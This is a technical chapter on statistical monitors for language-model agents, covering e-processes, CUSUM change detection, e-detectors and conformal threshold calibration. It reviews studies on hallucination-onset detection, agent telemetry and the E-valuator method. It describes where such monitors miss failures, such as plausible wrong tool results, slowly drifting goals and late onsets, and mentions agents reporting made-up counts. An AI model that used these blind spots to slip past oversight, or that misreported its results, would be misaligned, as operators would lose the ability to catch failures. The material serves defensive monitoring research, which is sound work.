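*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses e-processes to decide which answers a language model may release. The models are specialists trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic verifier scores each answer as right or wrong. A hospital might require that at most 5% of released answers fail this check. The model keeps learning during use, so its past answers aren't exchangeable with new ones.

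The method, CSA, works as follows:

1. The model answers each question five times. The share of matching answers, after calibration on past data, gives a confidence score.
2. CSA considers 15 possible cut-offs for this score. For each one, a gambler bets that the answers above the cut-off fail less often than the permitted rate *r*.
3. For every answer above the cut-off, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ(*f* − *r*), where *f* is 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it passes.
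4. When the wealth reaches 30/δ, CSA certifies the cut-off. It then releases answers according to the most permissive certified cut-off, and releases nothing if there is none.

The monitors discussed so far let the agent continue until there is evidence of failure. CSA instead withholds answers until there is evidence of safety, which in terms of intervals means waiting until an upper limit on the failure rate falls below *r*.

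With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the observed failure rate among released answers stays below *r* plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers, so with a 5% budget the observed failure rate can still exceed 5% early on. The proof also assumes that more confident answers fail less often, and that a safe cut-off doesn't become unsafe as the model changes. If a safe cut-off can become unsafe, CSA has to withdraw its certificates periodically, and reissuing them takes about 100 to 400 answers.

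Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on 480 streams of questions from eight medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical benchmarks. The failure rate never exceeded *r* in any of them. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With *r* at 20%, CSA released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those failed. In another 100 streams, built from five pairings of a benchmark with a model that kept training between rounds, CSA again kept the failure rate within the limit and released at least half of the answers. Each of these streams repeated its recorded answers in shuffled order, so together they provide less evidence than 100 independent streams would.

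When the questions were deliberately put in an unfavourable order, CSA never violated the limit in 160 streams, but in 9 of the 16 settings it never released an answer. This contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim that CSA avoids complete refusal in every setting. Six of the nine competing methods released at least one answer in every setting, but each violated the limit in at least 81 of the 160 streams.

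CSA also needs many outcome labels. The verifier has to check even the withheld answers, because otherwise CSA could never certify the more permissive cut-offs. Checking only a random tenth of the answers keeps the guarantee but can make certification take up to ten times as long. When a check gives an instant result before release, an operator could simply withhold every answer that fails it. CSA is therefore most useful when the outcome becomes known only after release.

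## CUSUM and failures that begin partway through a run

An e-process that starts at step 1 counts every healthy step as evidence against failure and keeps that evidence for the rest of the run. In the flag example, it takes about 46 steps to detect a failure that begins after 50 healthy ones, because it must first regain the 11.3 nats it lost during the healthy steps (a nat is a unit of evidence on the natural-log scale).

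The operator wants to know whether the agent is failing now. The evidence from the first 50 steps is correct, but it is evidence about whether the agent has been failing since step 1.

### Resetting the total to zero

In 1954 E. S. Page, who was working on factory inspection, proposed a simple remedy now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as the SPRT but never lets the total fall below zero:

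$$S_0=0,\qquad S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right).$$

The monitor raises the alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold *h*. Whenever $S_t$ is above zero, it equals the largest total that any starting step would have given:

$$S_t=\max_{1\le s\le t}\ \sum_{i=s}^{t}\ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)} .$$

CUSUM therefore does the work of a separate one-sided test from every possible onset, but it has to store only one number.

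While the agent in the flag example is healthy, $S_t$ stays close to zero. One flag raises it from zero to 1.39, and four unflagged steps bring it back to zero. When a failure begins, $S_t$ is at zero or slightly above, so it has to rise by at most *h*, however long the agent has been healthy.

Without the reset, an agent can be slow to discard outdated memories. Some language-model agents store the answers to problems they have solved and reuse them later, which causes errors when the underlying facts change. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied how such systems decide to discard a stored answer. Many systems count successes and failures and discard the answer when the failures catch up with the successes. A counter with no upper limit on its credit works like the e-process started at step 1, because failures must first use up all the credit from the healthy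 period. On a stream of questions whose facts the researchers edited, two such counters had left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM based on likelihood ratios.

CUSUM can also detect desirable changes. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it to stop a reasoning model once its answer had settled. They measured the model's uncertainty about its provisional answer after each reasoning step. This uncertainty tends to fall abruptly. In their data, provisional answers were right less than 20% of the time before the fall and more than 60% of the time after it. Stopping at the CUSUM alarm used 11.1% fewer tokens and gave an average accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 59.8% and 58.7% for two competing stopping rules.

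### From average run length to a run-level guarantee

A monitor that can start accumulating evidence at any step has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold than the e-process. We can work out how much higher by imagining that a new gambler arrives before every step with 1 unit of money and bets from then on that the run is failing. Each gambler's fortune is the likelihood ratio since they arrived. CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the largest fortune.

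In a healthy run all the bets are fair, so the gamblers' combined wealth at a stopping time equals, on average, the amount they brought in, which is the average number of steps. At the alarm, the richest gambler alone holds at least $e^h$. It follows that

$$E[\tau\mid\text{healthy}]\ \ge\ e^h .$$

This is the classical bound on the average run length (ARL). The same argument gives a run-level guarantee if the gamblers also stop at step *n* when no alarm has sounded by then. They have brought in at most *n* units, and in every run with an alarm they hold at least $e^h$, so

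$$P(\tau\le n\mid\text{healthy})\ \le\ n\,e^{-h}.$$

For a run of 100 steps and α = 0.05, $e^h$ must be 2,000, so *h* is 7.6. A failing run gains 0.311 nats per step, so the alarm comes about 24 steps after the failure begins. Overshoot lengthens this delay slightly, but further resets roughly cancel the effect. CUSUM's delay is about half that of the e-process started at step 1 when the failure follows 50 healthy steps, but more than twice as long when the run fails from the start, because that e-process then needs only about 10 steps.

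The bound *n*·$e^{-h}$ is cautious because it adds up the money of all the gamblers, while CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's. With *h* = 7.6, the flag monitor would raise a false alarm in about 0.5% of healthy runs, and its ARL would be roughly 17,000 instead of 2,000. A designer who trusts the assumed healthy distribution could lower the threshold to about 5.2, which would raise the false-alarm rate to close to 5% and cut the delay to roughly 16 steps.

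Some failures start too late to be caught. With the threshold at 7.6 and the total at zero, the alarm takes six flagged steps in a row to go off. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of failures ended the run within three steps of onset, and a monitor with this threshold would miss all of them.

### Spreading the stake over starting steps

An e-process can also account for a failure that begins late, and its guarantee applies to the whole run without conversion. The monitor divides its unit into 100 equal parts and starts a new bet with one part at each step, keeping the unused parts in reserve, rather than betting the whole unit from step 1. Each bet is fair in a healthy run, so the total is still a test martingale, and the threshold for α = 0.05 is still 20.

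If the failure begins at step 51, the bet that starts there has only 0.01 units. It must grow 2,000-fold to reach 20 by itself, which again takes ln 2,000 = 7.6 nats, or about 24 steps. The delay matches CUSUM's because this rule is nearly the same as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which gives every gambler a full unit and stops when their combined wealth reaches 2,000. Dividing every stake by 100 and stopping at 20 is equivalent, apart from the reserve, which never exceeds 1.

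Because the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the fortunes of all the gamblers, it reaches a given threshold no later than CUSUM and often a few steps earlier. Its actual false-alarm rate is also closer to the allowed limit, at between 2% and 3% in the flag example. The choice between Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM matters less than what happens when a run continues beyond step 100. The e-process keeps its 5% limit indefinitely but has no money left for new bets. CUSUM can still detect new failures, but its bound on false alarms rises with every step.

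The stakes don't have to be equal. When the length of the run is unknown, Saha and Ramdas suggest stakes that fall slowly with the starting step *s*, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{s\,(1+\ln s)^2}.$$

These add up to a finite amount over infinitely many steps, so the false-alarm rate stays below α however long the run lasts. However, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the onset time. If a failure began after 10,000 healthy steps, the flag monitor would need about 56 steps to detect it.

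The next table compares four ways of dividing the initial unit in the flag example. The delays are in steps and ignore overshoot. In every case, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% over 100 steps.

| Division of the initial unit | Failure from step 1 | Failure after 50 healthy steps |
|---|---|---|
| All on step 1 | 10 | 46 |
| Evenly over 100 steps | 24 | 24 |
| Half on step 1, half evenly over 100 steps | 12 | 27 |
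| Falling stakes, for a run of any length | 11 | 34 |

The third option is attractive for agents because many runs are wrong from the start and many others go wrong later. In either case, it is only two or three steps slower than the better of the first two options.

### The shortest possible delay

Could a cleverer rule react faster than CUSUM? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, answered this for the hardest case. Let ν be the number of healthy steps before the failure. Lorden judged a rule by its mean delay for the worst possible onset, after the least helpful possible scores before that onset:

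$$J(\tau)=\sup_{\nu\ge0}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_\nu\bigl[(\tau-\nu)^+\mid x_1,\dots,x_\nu\bigr].$$

For CUSUM, the least helpful history is one that leaves the total at zero. Among all rules with an ARL of at least γ, none can do better than

$$J(\tau)\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}\,(1+o(1))\qquad\text{as }\gamma\to\infty .$$

The divergence *D* is the average evidence per failing step, 0.311 nats in the flag example. The *o*(1) term shrinks to zero as γ grows, so the bound is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, where CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ attains it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result of its kind.

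Fifteen years later, *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the restriction to very rare false alarms. If the threshold gives an ARL of exactly γ, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case mean delay of all rules with an ARL of at least γ. *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* (Ritov, 1990) gave a second proof, which shows that CUSUM is the best response to an onset chosen by a particular random mechanism.

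These results require independent scores with one known distribution before the onset and another known distribution after it. Agents' scores rarely meet any of these conditions. The results also define optimality in terms of the average run length, but an operator whose runs end after 100 steps cares about false alarms within those 100 steps.

More recent work addresses that second limitation. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) limit the probability of a false alarm before the run ends. They replace the mean delay with a latency that the monitor may exceed only with a chosen small probability, which suits an operator who needs most failures stopped in time. They derive a lower bound on this latency and build detectors whose latency grows at the same order as the bound as runs get longer. For runs of unknown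 length, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, use a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time, which has much the same effect as the slowly falling stakes.

### When the assumed failure is wrong

Like the SPRT, CUSUM depends on the assumed failing rate. If the flag monitor is designed for a rate of 40% but the failing agent is flagged on only 20% of steps, the total still tends to drift down, and the reset only keeps it from falling below zero. An alarm then requires a chance cluster of flags, which takes roughly 200 steps on average with *h* = 7.6. A monitor designed for 20% would still need about 150 steps, so neither is of much use in a 100-step run. A failure this mild provides too little evidence per step to detect a late onset while keeping the 5% guarantee.

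Zhou and colleagues show that designers often assume a particular failure rate after the change without noticing. A counter that adds 1 for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success and stops at zero is a CUSUM. If a fresh memory fails 5% of the time, this counter is the optimal detector for a jump to 95%. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, the counter still tends to fall, and its detection delay grows as a power of the ARL rather than logarithmically.

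The correct weights come from the likelihood ratio. If the failure rate changes from 5% to 25%, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. A counter with these weights detects the change after 41 uses at an ARL of about 160,000 uses, and after 54 uses at an ARL of about 3 million. The equal-weight counter takes 5.7 and 13 times as long, respectively.

### E-detectors: change detection without known distributions

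*E-detectors* extends the argument about arriving gamblers to cases where nobody can write down a likelihood ratio. An e-detector is a nonnegative process *M* that satisfies

$$E[M_\tau]\ \le\ E[\tau]$$

at every stopping time τ and under every distribution that counts as healthy. The only difference from an e-process is that the limit rises by 1 per step instead of staying at 1. An alarm at *M* ≥ *A* then gives an ARL of at least *A*, by the same short proof as for CUSUM.

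To build one, start a new e-process at every step and add them all up, or take the largest. If each step multiplies the wealth by the same factor $L_t$ for every gambler, both versions have simple recursions:

$$M_t^{\text{sum}}=L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{sum}}+1),\qquad M_t^{\text{max}}=L_t\,\max(M_{t-1}^{\text{max}},\,1).$$

When $L_t$ is a likelihood ratio, these are the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and CUSUM. But $L_t$ can be any bet whose expected value is at most 1 in a healthy run. For example, the bet 1 + λ(*x* − 0.1), where *x* is a verifier's suspicion score, is valid as long as the average score in a healthy run is at most 0.1.

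When the healthy distribution is unknown, the threshold *A* cannot be lowered by simulation. *E-detectors* therefore recommends using the sum rather than the maximum, because the sum has the same guarantee and reaches the same threshold sooner. As with e-processes, averaging over several stakes λ preserves the guarantee, but choosing the stake that looks best in hindsight generally invalidates it.

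If the failing scores are independent and identically distributed, the mean delay is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{D}+\frac{V}{D^2}+1,$$

where *D* and *V* are the mean and variance of ln $L_t$ in a failing run. With *A* = 2,000, this comes to about 33 steps in the flag example, against an actual delay of about 24 for CUSUM. Unlike Lorden's formula, it holds for any *A*, not only in the limit.

The paper's main example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The detector monitors the points difference in each game for a change in mean from −1 or less to more than 1. It assumes only that no game is decided by more than 80 points. With *A* = 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned. The example shows that a usable detector doesn't need a model of the scores, but that a mild change can take dozens of observations to detect.

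In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a version of Lorden's bound on detection delay for unknown distributions. The divergence in the formula becomes the distance from the failing distribution to the closest healthy one. They also construct detectors for bounded scores that attain the bound as the ARL grows. For yes-or-no flags that average at most 10% in healthy runs, the closest healthy distribution is the one with a 10% rate, so the limiting delay is the same as if the designer had known both rates.

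Sometimes even the healthy average is unknown, because some tasks naturally produce more flags than others. Saha and Ramdas handle this by computing a separate e-detector against every possible healthy distribution and raising the alarm only when the smallest of them reaches the threshold. The monitor then has to infer the normal level from the run itself. It can detect a change in level, but it misses a run that has been failing since step 1, because that run looks the same as a healthy one with a high flag rate.

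### Detecting the onset of a hallucination

A hallucination here is a passage that a language model makes up rather than draws from the documents it was given. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) asks how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model writes between the start of such a passage and the alarm. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations in the test set of 2,700 generated answers, 943 of which contained at least one. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the model's token probabilities and the output of a second model that judges whether one text follows from another.

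Itkin estimated that a hallucinated token provides 3.5 nats of evidence on average. At an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound is (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower at the same ARL.

| Detector | Mean delay among caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
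| Recurrent network, direct threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Both recurrent detectors, which carry a memory from token to token, caught under a third of the onsets. According to the study's abstract, every detector caught under a third, but the nonlinear classifier caught 40%.

Most of the gain in speed came from a better score rather than from accumulating evidence with CUSUM. The fastest detector in the table was 19.3 tokens faster than the slowest. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear classifier accounts for 12.9 of those tokens and adding CUSUM for another 4.5, while the remaining 1.9 are within the margin of error. A textbook CUSUM that modelled the 33 measurements as independent normal variables took about 41 tokens, because its likelihood ratio was wrong and it accumulated mostly noise.

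Itkin divides the ninefold gap between 11.5 tokens and the bound into two parts:

- The network compresses the 33 measurements into one score, which provides only 0.78 nats per token instead of 3.5. This makes the predicted delay 4.5 times as long, at 5.9 tokens.
- The other factor of about two arises because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for correlation predicts 126 tokens, which is far too many, so this part of the gap has a measurement but no good theory.

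Recalibrating the score can't recover the missing evidence, since multiplying every score by a constant scales the threshold and the drift equally. Adding a measurement of how far repeated answers contradict each other raised the available evidence by 0.83 nats but didn't shorten the delay. One reason may be that hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones more in the spread of their measurements than in the average, and a running total of one score mainly detects a shift in the average.

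The bound of 1.3 tokens is also uncertain. It relies on the same normal model with which the textbook CUSUM performed so badly, although a different estimate of the evidence gives a similar 1.6 tokens. It also assumes independent tokens, and Lorden's formula is accurate only for very large ARLs. The bound applies to the average delay over all onsets, while the 11.5-token average includes only the caught ones. If each miss counts as the longest possible delay, the detectors average 56 to 66 tokens, more than 40 times the bound.

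An ARL of 100 tokens is also a very loose standard for these answers, which are about 120 tokens long. If false alarms came independently, around 70% of the clean answers would have at least one. A run-level false alarm rate of 1% would require an ARL of roughly 12,000, which doubles the theoretical delay because ln 12,000 is about twice ln 100. The average hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens long, so even with an ARL of 100, the typical alarm comes after the passage has ended.

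### Telemetry from language-model agents

Dubey applies CUSUM to whole agent runs and needs no examples of failure. The monitor reads three channels at each step: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action such as its type, duration and errors. For each channel, a small recurrent network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step. The prediction error, standardised against healthy runs, gives a surprise $z_t$, and a CUSUM accumulates it:

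$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-\kappa).$$

The constant κ makes the total drift down while the agent behaves normally. Each channel has its own total, because averaging over all the channels would hide a change in one small channel. The monitor raises the alarm when the largest total reaches a threshold. In simulations, this arrangement contributed more than the choice of network did.

Surprise is not a log-likelihood ratio, so neither the ARL bound nor Moustakides's theorem applies. Dubey instead sets the threshold by replaying healthy runs and choosing a value that only 5% of them exceed. CURA, the monitor for desktop agents, also has a CUSUM alarm.

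The collection contains 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, and 770 of those runs used live agents and real tools. Dubey injected a fault at a known step in 1,002 runs and compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler detector that measures how unusual each step is and keeps no memory of earlier steps. CUSUM's advantage depended on how many steps remained after the fault.

| Steps remaining after onset | CUSUM's advantage in recall |
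|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The theory predicts this pattern, because a running total needs time to grow. The same dependence was more severe on AFTraj-2K, where the CUSUM monitor caught 51% of the failures that began with at least nine steps left in the run, compared with 17% for the memoryless detector. Neither caught any failure that began with three or fewer steps left, and the CUSUM monitor caught only 4.8% of failures overall.

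Recall also varied with the kind of fault. Across nine sets of runs by live agents, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in a loop and 17% to 100% of those with a chain of tool errors. In four of the five sets with abrupt changes of goal, it caught 66% to 86% of them. Recall was only 0% to 20% when a tool returned the wrong document, and 5% to 50% when it returned garbled data.

The weak results come from faults that leave the agent's telemetry normal. An agent that receives a wrong but well-formed number usually continues just as it would with the right one, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Adding measurements of the content of tool results raised the recall for such faults from 27% to 58%, but a plausible wrong value remains undetectable without an outside reference. The monitor also misses goals that drift slowly, because each step is easy to predict from the one before.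 Among 11 failures that arose without any injected fault, the monitor caught one of three made-up counts. It missed all seven runs in which the agent stopped, but a few lines of code that check for an empty or unfinished last step caught them all without a false alarm.

Simple checks did better than the monitor on other failures too. On one set of runs, Dubey used the tool results the agent had received to recalculate each total it reported. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Also checking that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. These checks work only for tasks whose results a program can verify, and a check on the final total comes too late to stop a run early. The monitor is therefore most useful for long runs in which the agent's behaviour goes wrong,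 and it needs to be recalibrated for each deployment.

### A poor result in reinforcement learning

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared CUSUM with seven other detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained policy has to land a spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 healthy runs and then scored 20 faulty runs for each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control or a gradual change in the craft's response. The faults began at step 166 of 500.

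CUSUM came last among the eight detectors. The main measure was the probability that a detector scores a step in a faulty run higher than the same step in a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. CUSUM averaged 0.495, while the best detector, which learns how each action should change the state, averaged 0.874. With a threshold low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps, CUSUM would also flag 81% of clean ones, the highest share of any detector. Its mean detection delay was 145.5 steps out of a possible 334. CUSUM did not lead even on the gradual change, the fault the researchers had expected it to suit.

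A landing is a difficult setting for a CUSUM with a fixed reference value. The craft's speed, height and tilt change throughout a healthy descent, so the running total can grow even when nothing is wrong. In clean runs, late steps scored higher than early ones with a probability of 0.64, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Greenberg and Mannor found the same problem with rewards, whose normal level depends on the step. A reference value that varies with the step would probably help.

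The delays are also hard to interpret, because each detector used its own rule for setting the threshold, and a detector already in alarm when the fault began was counted as having no delay. For a fault that affected only the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest delay of the eight detectors, 146 steps, yet its scores separated faulty from clean steps slightly worse than chance. Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a demonstration of their framework on one environment and one policy, so it doesn't show that CUSUM is a poor choice for reinforcement learning in general. None of the eight detectors applied CUSUM to the best detector's prediction errors, which would have been closer to Dubey's monitor.

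## Thresholds calibrated on whole past runs

Dubey set the threshold of the surprise-based CUSUM by replaying healthy runs. The same approach works for any statistic a monitor can compute, including a language model's guess that a task will fail. Several recent monitors for agents and robots use it.

### One maximum per run

A monitor flags a run at some step exactly when the highest value that its statistic reaches in that run exceeds the threshold. If $M_t$ is the statistic after step *t* and *c* is the threshold, then

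$$P(M_t>c\ \text{at some step})=P\left(\max_t M_t>c\right).$$

The designer can summarize each run's many scores by their maximum, and needs a threshold that this maximum exceeds in only a fraction α of healthy runs. If low scores signal trouble, the designer uses the minimum instead and looks for scores below the threshold.

Scores within a run may depend on each other in any way, and their normal level may change from the first step to the last, because each run's maximum score already reflects both. The method assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, so it doesn't need the two known distributions that Wald's test requires or the limit on the average score that a bet requires.

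With a finite number of past runs, the threshold that exactly 5% of their maxima exceed is slightly too low, because it fits those runs better than it fits the next one. The correction is to sort the *n* healthy maxima from lowest to highest and use the one at rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 healthy runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 95, so four past maxima lie above the threshold. The maximum of a new healthy run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old and new maxima, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula asks for a rank that doesn't exist, and no finite threshold supports a 5% guarantee.

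When a verifier outputs round numbers, runs often have the same maximum score. With such ties, the guarantee holds only if the monitor raises the alarm when a score exceeds the threshold, not when it equals it. If every healthy run peaked at the same score, a monitor that fired at that score would halt them all.

### On average or with high probability

The 5% in this example is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. An operator uses only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may have a higher false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration runs, the true rate exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 9% for about one set in 20.

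A stricter guarantee limits the risk of an unlucky set. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the threshold's true false-alarm rate is at most α. Statisticians call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer uses the smallest rank *k* for which

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,1-\alpha)\ge k\bigr)\le\delta ,$$

where Bin(*n*, 1 − α) is the number of successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. The threshold is too low only if at least *k* past maxima fall below the value that a share 1 − α of all healthy maxima stay under, and the inequality keeps the chance of that at δ or less.

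The table compares the two guarantees for 99 healthy runs, with α and δ both at 5%.

| | On average | With probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Past maxima above the threshold | 4 | 1 |
| Average false-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 44% | 4% |
| Fewest healthy runs needed | 19 | 59 |

The stricter guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive, but the loss shrinks as more healthy runs are collected. With 1,000 healthy runs, 38 of their maxima can lie above the threshold, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.9%.

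Two general methods provide these guarantees. Conformal risk control provides the average one. It picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{j+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where *j* is the number of past healthy runs that the threshold would flag. For false alarms, this is the rank formula in another form.

Learn-then-Test gives the stricter guarantee. It goes through candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, testing for each the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate is above α. A threshold passes if the data reject that hypothesis, and the method stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It needs no Bonferroni correction because a looser threshold always raises at least as many false alarms. The method therefore errs only if it wrongly passes the first unacceptable threshold, and that test has an error rate of at most δ. With the 99 runs above, an exact binomial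 test passes a threshold only if at most one past run crosses it, as in the table.

### E-valuator: an estimated likelihood ratio

Sadhuka and colleagues combine the stricter guarantee with an estimate of Wald's likelihood ratio. Their method, E-valuator, needs past runs with a verifier's score at every step and a label for whether the final answer was right. The method has four steps:

1. Split the labelled runs at random into two halves.
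2. For every step *t*, use the first half to train a classifier that predicts, from the scores up to step *t*, the probability $f_t$ that the run will succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.
3. Convert each prediction into an estimated likelihood ratio, where π is the overall share of runs that succeed:

$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-f_t}{f_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

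4. Record the highest ratio in each successful run of the second half, and set the threshold at the rank that the PAC rule gives.

The formula in step 3 divides the odds of failure after seeing the scores by the odds before seeing them. Suppose 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the present run a 30% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 2:3 to 7:3, so the estimated likelihood ratio is 3.5.

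The classifier takes the whole history of scores as input, so it can learn how they depend on each other. It can also learn from the length of a run, because the classifier for step *t* trains only on runs that reached that step, while π covers all runs. If failed runs tend to last longer, merely reaching a late step raises the ratio.

#### Why estimation error breaks the 1/α rule

The first version of *E-valuator*, from December 2025, also offered a rule that skips the fourth step and raises the alarm when the estimated ratio reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality would limit the false-alarm rate to α if the ratio were exact, but it doesn't cover an estimate.

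In the flag example, suppose the designer estimates the healthy flag rate at 8% when it is really 10%. A flag then multiplies the ratio by 5 instead of 4, and an unflagged step multiplies it by 0.65. In a healthy run the average multiplier is 1.087 instead of 1, so the expected ratio reaches 2.3 after ten steps. The process is no longer a test martingale, so the proof of Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it.

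E-valuator estimates the ratio from scratch at each step, so its errors don't multiply in this way. But a long run still has many steps at which a single overestimate could push the monitor over the threshold. In the first version, Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on online chess games that often lasted more than 50 moves. The chess engine Stockfish scored each position, and the null hypothesis was that White would win. At low values of α, the 1/α rule raised more false alarms than α allows, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to estimation error in long games. The revision of May 2026 drops chess and keeps the 1/α rule only in a randomized variant, as a baseline. That variant exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of six datasets.

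Estimation errors can't invalidate the calibrated threshold, because any function of the scores has a maximum in each run, whether or not it resembles a likelihood ratio. Bad estimates only lower the recall. With only 50 labelled solutions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the false-alarm rate and the recall both varied more between random splits than with larger sets. The agent solved 58% of these problems, so half of the 50 runs would contain about 15 successes, which can't support any α below 18% at δ = 5%. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred labelled runs sufficient.

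#### Results

The experiments tested tool-calling agents on question answering and school mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4 on harder problems. The verifier was either the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the chance of success after every tool call, or a process-reward model. For each of 50 random splits, Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest.

HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers combine facts from several articles. The first version gives these figures for it at α = 0.5.

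| Rule | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier score below α | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator with calibrated threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator with 1/α rule | 21% | 62% |

E-valuator with the calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate 13 percentage points lower than the recalibrated score's, and its recall was three points lower. The comparison between the two E-valuator rules is less informative, because both apply a threshold to the same ratio. The calibrated rule comes closer to the false-alarm rate that the user asked for, but it doesn't separate good runs from bad ones any better. With a target of 21%, it would give about the same monitor as the 1/α rule did.

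A limit of 50% is also far too loose for a monitor that halts runs, since it would stop nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. The verifiers were weak too. Across the six datasets of the revised version, they scored a successful run above a failed one with a probability of only 0.59 to 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. No threshold on such scores can give high recall with few false alarms.

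E-valuator saved some computation when used as a stopping rule. On MATH, it used 81% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 58% without a monitor to 50%. Thresholds on the raw or recalibrated score needed more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same 50% accuracy.

#### A calibrated score with 50% false alarms

A verifier's score is calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, so that 30% of the runs with a score of 30% succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues show by counterexample that, even with a calibrated score, flagging only runs that score 1% or less does not guarantee a false alarm rate below 1%.

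Suppose a verifier's scores are calibrated, and it gives 99% of runs a score of 0.5% and the other 1% a score of 50%. Among 100,000 runs, 99,000 receive the low score, and 495 of them succeed. The other 1,000 receive the high score, and 500 of them succeed. The rule flags every run with the low score, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate is 49.7%.

A score is calibrated if it matches the chance of success among runs with that score. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a successful run gets a low score, which also depends on how common success is. The example checks each run only once, so this problem is separate from the problem of repeated checks.

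### One threshold on the raw score

Schirmer and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether estimating the likelihood ratio is worth the effort. Their monitor raises the alarm at the first step where the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated one version of the threshold by conformal risk control, for the average guarantee, and another with a bound that holds with high probability. They compared both versions with both E-valuator rules on the same scores and calibration runs.

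In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted problems from MATH while a process-reward model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B got 26%. The guarantee held for every calibrated threshold. At α = 0.05 and 0.1, the levels where an operator would most want the 1/α rule to hold, the rule exceeded its limit on Mistral-7B.

With the same kind of guarantee, the raw-score threshold and the calibrated E-valuator had about the same recall. The raw-score threshold raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, while both versions of E-valuator took much longer.

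E-valuator still had the highest recall in some tests. Its 1/α rule did so on MATH at small values of α, although with Mistral-7B this came with too many false alarms. The calibrated E-valuator had the highest recall on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The general-purpose safety model Llama Guard provided the scores for that test, and no monitor's recall reached 80%. On FineHarm, a similar dataset with a verifier trained for the task, the raw threshold had the highest recall, close to 100%. The explanation may be that the history of scores helps most when no single score is decisive, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

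The delays cover only the caught failures, so they penalize a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the run. The revised *E-valuator* reports the opposite result for HotpotQA. At α = 0.4, E-valuator detected unsuccessful runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for a baseline called the PAC verifier, presumably a calibrated threshold on the verifier's own score. The datasets, verifiers and definitions of delay all differ, so neither result shows which method is faster in general.

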